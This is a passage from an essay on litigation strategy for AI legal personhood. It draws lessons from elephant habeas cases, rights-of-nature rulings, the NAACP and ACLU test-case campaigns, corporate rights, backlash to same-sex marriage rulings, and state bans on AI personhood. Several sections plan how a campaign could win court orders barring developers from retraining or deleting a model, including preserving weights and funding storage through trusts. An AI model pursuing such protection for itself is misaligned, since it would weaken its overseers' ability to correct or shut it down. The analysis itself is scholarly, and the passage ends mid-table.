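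In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a case about zoo elephants, the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously decided that "person" in the state's habeas corpus statute means a human being, so the common law was irrelevant. The court added that it would have ruled the same way under the common law, because the Project's case rested mainly on one concurring opinion and two dissents from lawsuits it had lost. The Project had also conceded at the hearing that it wasn't asking the zoo to set the elephants free.

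Michigan's Court of Appeals ruled against seven chimpanzees in October 2025. Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case* notes that the zoo did not have to file an answer. The state constitution protects the writ of habeas corpus, but the judges held that a statute determines who can use it. They said an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point", according to CBS News. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), with Justice Elizabeth Welch dissenting. The Project asked for reconsideration in August 2026, and the outcome is not known. Because the Court of Appeals published its opinion, trial judges throughout Michigan have to follow it.

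In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge issued a habeas order for the Pittsburgh Zoo's elephants, and the Nonhuman Rights Project celebrated it in an email headed *History made* (2026). A court dismissed the petition four weeks later. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in a short opinion, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (2026), in which Judge Kunselman wrote, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." The opinion is non-precedential, so it did the Project less harm than the Michigan ruling.

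The Project's best remaining chance is in Hawaii, where it sued on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. An appeals court rejected the petition in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu* (2026). Judge Hiraoka held that elephants are not persons, that Hawaii's habeas statute replaced the common law writ, and that even the common law writ was only for persons. Two colleagues wrote that they sympathised with the elephants but that the Project should take the matter to the legislature.

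Hawaii's Supreme Court then agreed to hear the case. Fahey filed his brief in support, and the judges heard argument on 9 November 2026 in a school theatre before about 500 pupils. Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, explains that the Project is asking only for a hearing on whether the elephants can go free. No ruling is known as of early December 2026. Even a narrow win would be the first from any American state's highest court, and would give other judges a majority opinion to read alongside Fahey's concurrence and the two New York dissents.

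### Which of these reasons would apply to an AI system

The argument from duties could be weaker against an AI agent that can follow a court order than against an elephant. But DiFiore's main reason for denying Happy the writ was that it protects humans because they are human, and an AI system also fails that test.

Several of the other reasons would be harder for an AI system to overcome. The elephants' lawyers could name a sanctuary, but it is unclear what releasing a language model would mean, since moving its files to another company's computers would only give it a new keeper. The fear of endless claims would also be stronger, because a developer can make a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon. Where a habeas statute uses the word "person", judges could give the same easy answer they gave about elephants, that the petitioner is not one. Habeas corpus therefore looks poorly suited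 to AI rights claims. A campaigner who wants to stop a company deleting a model would do better to ask for an injunction, an order forbidding a particular act, but would still have to show that the model has a right the deletion would violate.

An AI campaign would also lack some of the evidence that the Project had. In New York and Colorado, nobody seriously disputed that elephants are intelligent animals with complex social lives, and the Project still lost. An AI company would contest claims about what its model feels or wants.

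### Animals and rivers abroad

Campaigners have done better in Latin America. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Argentina described Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, as a subject of rights, but it gave little explanation and sent the case to another court. In a separate lawsuit the next year, a city judge, Elena Liberatori, recognised Sandra as a subject of rights under the civil code and the country's animal cruelty law, and ordered the city to give her suitable living conditions. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

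A more radical ruling came in 2016, when a trial judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and, as Wise reports, called her a "non-human legal person". No Argentine statute provided for this. The judge drew on the constitution's protection of the environment and adapted habeas corpus herself because she found no better procedure. Cecilia moved to a sanctuary in Brazil in 2017. Both sides had agreed to the transfer, so neither asked a higher court to review the judge's reasoning. The lack of review helped Cecilia, but it left a ruling that other Argentine judges are free to ignore.

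Ecuador's constitution has expressly given rights to nature since 2008. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived with a librarian for 18 years when the authorities seized her in 2019. She died in a zoo within weeks, before the librarian filed for habeas corpus. In 2022 the Constitutional Court held that the rights of nature protect individual wild animals, and that both the authorities and the librarian had violated Estrellita's rights. The ruling binds other judges, and the court ordered officials to write new rules for seized animals and to draft an animal rights bill.

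In Colombia, communities along the polluted Atrato river used a constitutional procedure to sue the government over illegal mining. The Constitutional Court ruled for them in 2016 and, on its own initiative, declared the river a subject of rights. It based this on the constitution's protection of the environment and of the communities' cultures. The river gained official guardians, including members of the communities, but illegal mining and mercury pollution continued. The idea spread to Colombia's Supreme Court, which declared the Colombian Amazon a subject of rights in 2018. But in 2020 the Constitutional Court refused habeas corpus to a captive bear called Chucho, so campaigners can't assume that a court that has granted rights to a river will do the same for an animal.

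A ruling with less support in any legal text lasted less than four months. In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons in a case about encroachment on riverside land, though nobody had asked it to. The judges relied partly on old rulings that a Hindu idol can own property and sue, and they appointed state officials as the rivers' guardians. The state government appealed and asked, among other things, whether flood victims could now sue those officials. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July. The judges had given the rivers rights and duties without saying who would pay if the rivers did harm, and a court that declared an AI system a legal person would have to decide who pays for harm the system does.

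Even a win in a top court may not last. Wise cites a 2014 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised constitutional and statutory rights for animals. States then amended their laws to allow the bull-taming contests that the judgment had banned, and in 2023 a larger bench of the same court upheld the amendments.

The most durable of these rulings relied on written law. Ecuador's judges had a constitutional clause on the rights of nature, and New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person by statute in 2017. No known constitution has a comparable clause about machines. An advocate could argue that a conscious AI system deserves the same recognition as Estrellita, but would first have to persuade the judges that software is part of nature.

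### Filing in 18 places at once

inversecondemnation's *Hawaii Court of Appeals Elephants Are Not Persons* (2026), a post on a lawyer's blog, makes fun of the Project for filing in state after state with "guess all it takes is one". The joke contains a real strategy. Suppose a campaign files the same claim in 18 forums, the number in which Thaler filed, and has a 5 percent chance in each. The chance of losing any one case is 0.95. If the results are independent, the chance of losing all 18 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 0.40. The campaign therefore has about a 60 percent chance of at least one win.

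But the results aren't independent, because judges read each other's decisions. Hiraoka listed the Project's defeats in Michigan, Colorado, New York and Connecticut in a footnote, and Colorado's judges had already done much the same. If the cases finish one after another and each loss cuts the chance of winning in the next court by a tenth, the 60 percent falls to about 35 percent.

The courts may also share a reason to reject the argument. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that judges are open to it, in which case each court accepts it half the time, and a 90 percent chance that no judge anywhere will accept it. The campaign still has a 5 percent chance of winning in any single court, but its chance of winning at least once in 18 courts is only about 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that all of them will reject the argument.

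The Project's record alone can't show which of these accounts is right. It has lost in six states, not counting Hawaii, but a litigant with an independent 5 percent chance of winning in each would lose all six about 74 percent of the time. The judges' written reasons are better evidence. They mostly repeat one another, which suggests that the Project has been putting the same question to the same kind of judge.

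The 60 percent figure also gives every win equal weight. If only three of the 18 forums are top courts whose rulings bind other judges, the chance of winning in at least one of those is about 14 percent, even if the results are independent. A win anywhere else might help one claimant, as it helped Cecilia, and change nothing for others. A campaign with these odds should also expect about 17 losses, some of which will be binding.

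Filing in many forums makes more sense when they differ in ways that matter to the claim. Campaigners who lose in Colorado because of the word "person" learn a good deal about their chances in Pennsylvania but little about their chances under Ecuador's constitution.

### Forums for the four AI claims

| Status sought | Plausible forum | Attraction | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor or author | Courts of a country whose statute does not define the word and whose top court has not ruled | A refused applicant has standing and can usually appeal | Judges infer a human from the rest of the statute and cite the foreign rulings |
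| Contracting party | Private arbitration | The people involved can choose the rules and the arbitrators | A court asked to enforce the award finds that the AI system is not a legal person |
| Liable entity | A common law court hearing a negligence claim, such as the English High Court | Judges can extend negligence without a statute | The judge holds a company liable and never reaches the AI system's status |
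| Rights-holder | A constitutional court that has recognised non-human rights, such as Ecuador's | Loose standing, and rulings that are hard to undo | The constitution protects nature, which the judges decide does not include software |

Arbitration is the least obvious of these. Two companies could agree that their AI agents are the parties to a contract and that an arbitrator will settle any dispute on that basis. The arbitrator would probably accept this, but the decision would bind only the people who had agreed, and few lawyers would hear of it because arbitration is usually confidential. The treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards covers disputes between "persons, whether physical or legal". A losing company could therefore ask a judge to refuse enforcement, and the judge would have to decide whether the AI agents count as legal persons, despite the companies' agreement.

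Ecuador's advantage is that its constitution lets anyone demand protection for nature, so a campaigner for AI rights would not need an injury or a special relationship with the AI system. The main alternative would be an American state's highest court. Its judges could develop the common law without a clause about nature, but after the elephant cases they would probably send the campaigner to the legislature. Hawaii's pending decision will show whether any of those courts is ready to develop the common law for an animal.

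## Deciding the order of the cases

After finding a promising court, a campaign has to decide what to ask for first. Its lawyers usually start with a narrow request that a cautious judge can grant under existing law. They choose it so that the next court will find it hard to refuse the next request without contradicting the first ruling. They hold back claims that would probably fail, because a binding loss can do more harm than no ruling.

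Lawyers sometimes try to delay a ruling on a claim even in someone else's case. Tushnet (2004), in *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education*, gives an example from the American campaign against the death penalty. Courts were keeping people who objected to executions off juries in capital cases. The campaign's lawyers thought this made juries unrepresentative and more likely to convict. A lawyer outside the campaign reached the US Supreme Court first, and the campaign's lawyers doubted that he could prove the point about convictions. They filed an amicus brief (a brief from someone who is not a party) asking the Court to decide only whether the jury was representative. The Court left the question about convictions for later.

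### From law schools to Brown

The best-known sequence of test cases ended school segregation. In 1896 the Supreme Court had allowed states to separate the races as long as the facilities were equal. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) hired the lawyer Nathan Margold in 1930 to look for ways to challenge this rule. According to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All*, Margold confirmed in his report that separate schools were not equal in practice. He recommended federal lawsuits under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws.

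Margold had public schools in mind, but Charles Houston, who took over the legal work, began with graduate and professional schools. Southern states usually had a law school for white students and none for Black students, so the inequality was easy to prove. A good second law school for a few applicants would also be expensive. *The Debate over Strategies for Achieving Racial Equality*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, recounts that W. E. B. Du Bois, one of the NAACP's founders, vigorously opposed the plan.

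Donald Murray wanted to study law at the University of Maryland. The state had no law school for Black students but offered $200 scholarships for study elsewhere, and 380 people had requested application forms for about 50 awards. Writing for Maryland's highest court in *Pearson v. Murray*, Chief Judge Bond (1936) held that such a small chance of aid was not equal treatment. Since the state had only one law school, that school had to admit Murray. Bond accepted segregation itself and did not decide whether a more generous scholarship would have been enough. Maryland didn't appeal to the US Supreme Court, so the ruling bound no other state.

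Missouri offered Lloyd Gaines full tuition at a law school in a neighbouring state, and said it would open its own law school for Black students when necessary. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court answered the question Bond had left open, holding that a state must provide equality within its own borders, whatever its neighbours offer. The Court discussed the Maryland ruling with approval but still allowed separate schools, and Missouri opened a law school for Black students. Gaines disappeared in 1939, and the NAACP could not continue his case without him.

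*Sipuel* (1948) dealt with delay. The Court told Oklahoma to provide Ada Sipuel with a legal education as soon as it provided one to anyone else. Within weeks, the state set up a law school for her in the Capitol building, and the Court declined to intervene again.

By 1950 Texas had a separate law school with its own teachers and library, so in *Sweatt* the Court had to compare two existing schools. It gave weight to things the state could not easily buy, including the faculty's reputation, influential alumni and contact with the white students who would become most of the state's lawyers and judges. The same day, it decided *McLaurin*, which concerned a Black doctoral student at the University of Oklahoma. He had the same teachers and books as other students, but the university made him sit apart in the classroom, library and cafeteria. The Court held that this separation impaired his ability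 to study and exchange views with other students.

After *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, a state could hardly create a separate graduate school that the Court would accept as equal. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) extended the reasoning to children and held that segregated public schools are unequal even if their buildings and budgets match. In all of these cases, the Court had to decide what counts as equal treatment. Each win before *Brown* removed one way a state could claim to treat students equally, and made segregation more expensive for the states that kept it.

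### How much the NAACP planned

The order of the NAACP's school cases was less deliberate than it looks in hindsight. Stone (1990), reviewing Tushnet's book *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*, reports Tushnet's view that it is misleading to describe the campaign as carrying out an earlier plan. The NAACP had brought many school cases for reasons unrelated to strategy, and schools became a better target as the precedents accumulated. Its lawyers also sued over teachers' pay and won many of those cases in the early 1940s, but they had to find a new approach when some school boards replaced openly racial pay scales with "merit" ratings.

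The NAACP's lawyers rarely had many plaintiffs to choose from, because people who sued risked harassment. The families in Prince Edward County, Virginia, whose case became part of *Brown*, had first wanted a new segregated high school. Lawyers acting on their own also disrupted the planned order of cases. Tushnet describes how some took cases against racial restrictions on house sales to the Supreme Court from Michigan and Missouri, when the NAACP thought it had a better chance with one from California.

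The NAACP's lawyers had a clear goal but still improvised for 24 years, so a campaign for AI systems should be wary of any plan that depends on five cases arriving in the right order.

### Women's rights in the 1970s

Until 1971 the Supreme Court had never struck down a law for discriminating by sex. It upheld such laws if they had some rational basis. Laws that classified people by race faced "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws survive. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who led the Women's Rights Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wanted the Court to apply the same test to laws that classified people by sex.

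*Reed v. Reed* (1971) concerned an Idaho law on who should administer a dead person's estate. Harvard Magazine's *A Walk through History with Justice Ginsburg* (2009) quotes the law's rule that "males must be preferred to females". The rule was easy to challenge because Idaho had already repealed it. The Court struck it down without announcing a new legal test.

In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), an Air Force officer challenged a rule under which men automatically received a housing allowance for their wives, while women had to prove that their husbands depended on them. She won by eight votes to one, but only four justices supported strict scrutiny. Campbell (2002), in *Raising the Bar*, retells a journalistic account in which Justice Stewart privately offered to vote for strict scrutiny in the next sex discrimination case if Justice Brennan would decide this one on narrower grounds. Brennan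 refused, and strict scrutiny for sex discrimination never got a fifth vote. If the account is right, asking for a narrower ruling in 1973 might have secured strict scrutiny in a later case.

Ginsburg then made a five-year plan, starting with challenges to two sets of social security rules. The ACLU's Florida branch disrupted it by taking the case of Mel Kahn, a widower who wanted a tax exemption worth about $15 a year that the state gave only to widows. The national office learned of the case only after it had reached the Supreme Court. Ginsburg joined reluctantly to limit the damage, asked only for the ordinary test, and lost. TIME argues that this restraint saved the stronger argument for *Craig v. Boren* (1976), about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men at 21. In *Craig*, the Court adopted an intermediate test, which requires a law that classifies by sex to be substantially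 related to an important objective.

Several of these plaintiffs were men. Stephen Wiesenfeld's wife had been the main earner and died in childbirth, but only widows could receive the benefits that would have let him stay at home with their son. Franklin (2013), in *Justice Ginsburg's Advocacy and the Future of Equal Protection*, found an explanation for Ginsburg's use of male plaintiffs in a 1971 letter, where she credited the idea to "Mill and the Swedes". John Stuart Mill and Swedish reformers both thought that sex roles confine men as well as women. This differs from the reason people often assume, which is that male judges would sympathise with male plaintiffs.

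Critics think this approach narrowed the law. *Strategies of Difference* (1984) objects that women had to show they were "similarly situated" to men before they could claim equal treatment, which is difficult in a pregnancy case. Franklin replies that the Court adopted a broad principle against stereotypes and then applied it too narrowly.

An AI campaign would have a similar reason to use substitute plaintiffs, because users and owners can get standing more easily than an AI system can. But their wins may do less for the AI system than Wiesenfeld's win did for working women, who had been paying the same social security tax as men for less protection. If a user wins the right to keep talking to a chatbot, for example, the chatbot benefits only as long as the user chooses to exercise that right.

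### How companies gained constitutional rights

American companies won most of their constitutional protections without asking a court to declare them persons for all purposes. They were usually fighting a tax, a regulation or a prosecution, and claimed whatever right would help.

Georgia's tax collectors seized money from a branch of the Bank of the United States, and the bank sued them in federal court. In 1809 the Supreme Court ruled that the bank was not a citizen but could use the federal courts because of its members' citizenship. In 1819, Dartmouth College's trustees stopped New Hampshire from taking control of the college. The Court treated the college's charter as a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair.

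The railroad won *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) because state officials had wrongly included the value of its fences in its tax assessment. The judgment did not decide whether companies are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, although the case is commonly said to have made them so. Before the argument, Chief Justice Waite had said that the justices did not want to hear about whether the amendment's equal protection clause covered companies, because they all thought it did. The court reporter printed this remark at the head of the published case, and in 1889 the Supreme Court cited *Santa Clara* as having held that companies are persons under the amendment.

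So a point became settled law within three years, even though the justices had refused to hear argument on it and had decided the case on other grounds. The same could happen to the passing remarks in recent judgments that an AI system is not a person.

The railroad tax cases came closest to a litigation campaign. Southern Pacific and its allies raised the same constitutional argument in case after case. An earlier case ended without a Supreme Court ruling because the company paid the tax. But the railroad and its allies wanted lower taxes, and personhood was one of several arguments they used to seek them.

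Companies later won other rights in separate cases. In 1906 the Court gave them some protection against unreasonable searches. In 1936 it struck down a Louisiana tax on large newspapers in a suit brought by the companies that published them. *Citizens United* (2010) removed limits on companies' independent political spending. Ehrett says that business corporations can now broadly claim freedom of religion too. Their leading victory on religion, *Hobby Lobby* (2014), rested on a 1993 statute, so Congress could reverse it without amending the Constitution.

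This history offers limited encouragement to a campaign for AI systems. It shows that a party can gain rights one at a time without a general theory of personhood. But legislatures had already let companies own property, make contracts and sue before the first of these cases, and judges could often justify a company's right by pointing to the people behind it. An AI system has no shareholders whose rights a court could protect by protecting the system.

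### Who can choose the order

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why some litigants influence precedent more than others. "Repeat players", such as insurers and government departments, expect many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. "One-shotters", such as accident victims, rarely go to court and may have everything at stake. A repeat player can settle a case that might produce a bad rule, even if it has to overpay, and appeal a case that might produce a good one. A one-shotter should usually accept a settlement. Over time, precedents therefore tend to favour repeat players, even if judges are impartial.

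Galanter called his argument speculative, but he supported it with figures. The US government took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought. Some of that success came from good lawyers and the justices' trust in them, rather than from careful selection of cases.

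Ginsburg met this problem in 1972, when she hoped to argue the case of Susan Struck, an Air Force captain who faced discharge for having a baby. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the Air Force gave Struck a waiver that let her keep her job. The government then persuaded the Court that there was nothing left to decide, so Ginsburg never got to argue it.

One-shotters can overcome some of these disadvantages by organising. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs*, finds evidence that they do better when an organisation gives them experienced representation and can plan across many cases. In an earlier book, he concluded that lasting campaigns for rights need advocacy groups, specialist lawyers and steady money. Tushnet adds that the money can disappear. American legal aid lawyers who challenged welfare restrictions depended partly on federal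 funds, and Congress later limited what those funds could pay for.

AI developers are repeat players with large legal budgets, and they can settle with a sympathetic user on confidential terms. Thaler's volunteer lawyers showed that a campaign on the legal status of AI can last for years with little money, but they had a client who owned the machine and refused to compromise. A campaign for an AI system's own interests might not find a claimant as stubborn.

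A small group could spend less by waiting for someone else's case to reach an appeals court and then filing an amicus brief. Conservative legal groups in the United States did this when they had little money. This approach lets the group choose cases with good facts after someone else has paid for the trial, but the parties still control what evidence the court sees.

### A possible sequence for AI systems

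Suppose a campaign builds its cases around an AI agent that buys and sells machine parts. The campaign's lawyers hope to start with ordinary commercial questions and later seek protection for the agent itself.

| Step | Holding the campaign needs | Who would want it | How a later court could confine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of contracts | The agent's authority determines whether an order binds its user | Users who want to escape an order they had forbidden | Authority is a power to bind someone else |
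| Company managed by AI | The AI manager's decisions count as the company's | Founders, investors and lenders | Only the company is a legal person |
| Capacity to sue | The AI system can sue in its own name | Advocates, and perhaps investors who distrust the company's owner | The system was only acting for the company |
| Property | The AI system can own money itself | Donors, and owners who want to shift liability | A human trustee can hold the money |
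| Protection from alteration | The developer needs consent or a court's permission to retrain or delete the system | Advocates and attached users | No later step |

The first case is winnable, but the campaign needs the court to decide it by applying agency law's test of authority instead of the present rule that software is its user's tool. The supplier would argue for the tool rule, because it would be paid under that rule. The Ninth Circuit has also recently called an AI shopping assistant a tool, though in a case about computer access.

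A ruling that software can have authority to buy parts would give some support to the second step, since a judge may then find it easier to accept that software can manage the company that buys them. A statute like Delaware's draft would help much more, since the judge would only have to apply it. But Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in late 2025 according to Ehrett, would forbid AI systems to manage companies or own property. If it became law, it would block two of the five steps in that state, however its courts had ruled on contracts.

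The sequence becomes much weaker at the third step. A campaign might look for a company whose human owner is taking its money, and ask the court to let the AI manager sue to stop the owner. Shareholders can sometimes sue for a company when its managers refuse to, so the lawyers could present this as the reverse case. Winning would show that the manager can act for the company, but not that the AI system can itself be a party, and a court could avoid that question by appointing a person to run the lawsuit.

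A court could avoid the fourth request just as easily. Suppose a customer leaves $100,000 to keep the agent running. Many American states allow a trust to serve a purpose, with no human beneficiary, for up to 21 years. A trustee would own the money, and someone else could ask the court to make sure the trustee spent it properly. The agent would keep running without owning anything. Advocates could say the agent is the real beneficiary, as the elephants' lawyers said about pets, but the judge would not have to agree.

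Success in the first four steps would give little support to the fifth. Companies make contracts, sue and own property, yet their owners can rewrite their purposes, replace their managers and dissolve them. An AI system with the same powers could be just as easy to alter or close down. To protect it from retraining, a court would need evidence that retraining harms it, and rulings about motor parts or bank accounts would not provide that. The NAACP's later cases used the reasoning of its earlier ones, but in this sequence lawyers would have to switch from arguing that legal status is useful to arguing that the system deserves it.

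The chance of winning every case also falls with each case added. If each had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the campaign would have about a 3 percent chance of winning all five.

A campaign that mainly aims to stop deletion might do better with smaller requests about deletion itself. Courts already order companies to keep evidence, and a lawsuit over harm caused by a model could give a judge an ordinary reason to order the developer to preserve its weights. In a later case, litigants could ask the court to enforce a trust that pays for storage, and in a third, they could ask for an independent person to be heard before the developer deletes the weights. Later courts could confine these rulings too, since evidence is worth keeping only while someone needs it. But human litigants would have reasons to seek these rulings, which would make it possible to correct a mistake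 if better evidence about a model's interests appeared later.

Advocates would be wise to delay claiming that a particular model is conscious. If a court rejected the claim for lack of evidence, they might be able to bring a stronger case later, but a binding ruling that only living things can have legally protected interests would be much harder to overcome.

### Litigants whom nobody controls

The order of the cases is hard to control because anyone can file that claim. In an interview published by the ACLU, Aryeh Neier, who hired Ginsburg, says that it was harder to bring women's rights cases in an orderly sequence than school desegregation cases. Few lawyers could assemble the extensive evidence that a desegregation case needed, while many were eager to bring sex discrimination cases. A claim for a chatbot can need even less preparation. Seth Brunell, who had no lawyer, filed his with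 chat logs.

AI tools make such claims easier to write. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports on a study of 4.5 million American federal civil cases by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy. The share filed without a lawyer rose from 11 percent in 2022 to 16.8 percent in 2025. The researchers also ran 1,600 court documents through an AI-text detector, which flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and the timing alone can't prove that AI caused the increase, but one federal judge told Kim that she sees the connection in the filings she reads.

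The judge told Kim that AI-assisted filings are easier to understand, but people without lawyers still lose far more often than people with them, and the study found no improvement. For a campaign, this combination is worse than a large number of either incoherent claims or good ones. A judge who understands a weak argument for AI rights can reject it on its merits, whereas a confused version might have failed for a technical reason.

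Most of these losses would do limited damage, because the cases would end in a trial court or in a non-precedential opinion, which is what American appeals courts usually write when a party has no lawyer. But if one person appeals a bad case and the court publishes its opinion, that opinion could bind every trial judge in the state before the campaign has filed anything there.

An opponent can try to get a weak case decided first. A developer can settle a careful claim with good facts or grant the request voluntarily, as the Air Force did with Struck. It can refuse to settle a weak claim, ask the judge to rule that an AI system cannot be a party, and defend the ruling on appeal. If an advocate threatens to sue, the developer might go to court first and ask for a declaration that it may delete the model. American courts require a real dispute before they will issue such a declaration, and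 they will not hear a case that the two sides have staged.

Developers also have trouble coordinating. One may want a broad ruling that its software is not a legal person, while another is arguing that its software's words deserve constitutional protection. A judge can also decline to make such a broad ruling, because there is usually an easier reason to dismiss a weak claim, such as the claimant's lack of a lawyer or of any injury. A campaign that learns of such a case in time can file an amicus brief recommending dismissal for one of those reasons.

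## Foreseeing and answering backlash

A campaign can win in court and still lose in the legislature or at the ballot box. Scholars disagree about how often lawsuits cause such losses. Much of their evidence comes from the American campaign for same-sex marriage, which lasted more than 20 years.

### Same-sex marriage

In May 1993 Hawaii's Supreme Court held in *Baehr v. Lewin* that refusing marriage licences to same-sex couples was sex discrimination, and ordered a trial at which the state would have to justify it. Opponents in other states feared that couples would marry in Hawaii and demand recognition at home. Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in September 1996, before the trial had ended, and the House committee presented the bill in its report as a response to the Hawaii case. The Act allowed states to ignore same-sex marriages from other states and defined marriage in federal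 law as the union of a man and a woman. The Hawaiian couples won their trial that December. Two years later, voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature restrict marriage to opposite-sex couples, and the case failed.

In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled 4–3 in *Goodridge* that same-sex couples could marry. During 2004, voters in 13 states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage. Most of those states already banned it by statute, but a constitutional amendment is much harder to repeal and puts the question beyond the reach of state judges. By 2012 about 30 states had such an amendment.

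The US Supreme Court then struck down the federal definition in *Windsor* (2013) and every state ban in *Obergefell* (2015). Edith Windsor had standing because the 1996 Act had cost her $363,053 in estate tax when her wife died. James Obergefell sued because Ohio, which had amended its constitution in 2004, would not name him as the surviving spouse on his husband's death certificate. Opponents had passed these laws in reaction to earlier cases, and the harm the laws caused gave later campaigners grounds to sue.

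### Did the lawsuits cause the losses?

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues in *The Hollow Hope* that courts rarely bring about major social change alone, because they depend on others to carry out their rulings. In the second edition (2008), he applied this argument to same-sex marriage, which was then legal in very few states and newly banned in dozens. He thought campaigners should have tried to persuade voters and legislators first.

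Michael Klarman, a legal historian, explained in *Brown and Lawrence (and Goodridge)* (2005) why court rulings might provoke backlash. They draw attention to an issue, anger people who think judges are interfering, and change the order in which reforms would otherwise have come. In 2003 many Americans who opposed same-sex marriage would have accepted a law against firing employees for being gay, but *Goodridge* put marriage first. Klarman had earlier argued that *Brown v. Board of Education* caused racial moderates in the South to lose elections. The politicians who replaced them used violence against civil rights demonstrators, and northern viewers who saw it on television came to support new civil rights laws. On his account, a backlash can set a cause back for years and later help it.

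Thomas Keck replied in *Beyond Backlash* (2009) that critics of same-sex marriage litigation had exaggerated the losses and overlooked many of the gains. Vermont's legislature, for example, created civil unions in 2000 because the state's highest court had ordered it to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. Once marriage was a real possibility, civil unions became the moderate compromise. Many of the 2004 state amendments banning same-sex marriage also took away nothing that couples in those states could have had at the time. Voters also react against legislation. In 2009 Maine's voters repealed a same-sex marriage law that their legislature had passed.

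*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), by Benjamin Bishin and colleagues, used experiments to test part of the theory, since no one can observe what would have happened in 2004 without *Goodridge*. If gains for gay people provoke the public, people who have just learned of such a gain should become more hostile. The researchers randomly assigned participants in online experiments to read about gay rights or about something else, then compared their attitudes. They also compared public attitudes before and after the Supreme Court's marriage rulings of June 2013. They found no backlash in the general public, among groups inclined to dislike gay people, or among people whose psychological traits might make them lash out.

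A 2019 study by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found that anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose after *Obergefell* in states that had not. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment, but it tracked attitudes in the states where the Court had imposed the change.

These findings are compatible with Rosenberg's history, because a legislature can react without any change in public opinion. An organised group that already opposes a cause can use a ruling to raise money, draft a bill and get it onto the ballot. Bishin and his co-authors later argued that leaders of such groups, more than an angry public, drove the opposition to gay rights. A campaign for AI systems should therefore watch organised opponents and legislators more closely than opinion polls. Opinion about AI may also be less stable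 than opinion about marriage was in 2013, since few people have thought much about AI personhood and a single ruling could change their minds in either direction.

### Elephants, rivers and AI

American legislators have already reacted against legal personhood for AI, although no court has granted it. In several states they were responding to campaigns for animals and rivers.

When Representative Walt Brooks presented Utah's bill in 2024, he told a hearing that people were trying to get personhood for an elephant in New York. He meant Happy, whose lawyers had lost two years earlier. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that he also mentioned a Brazilian town that had used legal personhood to protect a river. The House passed the bill 58–11 and the Senate 19–6. The Nonhuman Rights Project called the bill a sign that its opponents were "rattled"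 by its growing support, though an advocacy group has an interest in that reading. Happy's case was also not the only cause, since campaigners in Utah wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and some of them spoke against the bill in committee. But Brooks's remark shows that even a lost case can help provoke a ban.

In February 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, where toxic algae had once made the tap water undrinkable for days, approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights. A farm sued the next day. That July the state legislature responded with a budget clause that stops nature or any ecosystem from suing in Ohio's trial courts. A federal judge struck down Toledo's measure in February 2020 because it was too vague, so it would have failed even without the clause, which remains in force.

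Something similar happened in Washington state, but the resulting bill also covered AI. Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, describes it in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review. In November 2024 voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities, calling it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill lists 11 prohibited categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri have the same list, copied with its definitions from Utah's law. Advocates for AI systems had no part in the Everett vote and could not have prevented it.

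The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill, which include chatbots running for office, companies appointing AI chief executives, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is proposing that AI can't be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability. Most of the other named sponsors are Republicans, so her bill is some evidence that the idea appeals to both parties.

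### The bans as of December 2026

Four states have enacted bans on AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) identifies Idaho's as the first. Tennessee's took effect in April, according to *Tennessee*, a tracker by the law firm Orrick, although Rost's June 2026 survey lists the bill as pending. The legislative sessions in Washington, South Carolina, Missouri and Oklahoma have ended, so sponsors there would have to reintroduce their bills in 2027. The most detailed proposal is Ohio's, which Strohacker (2025) summarises for the state legislature in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

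| Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 | Main provision on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
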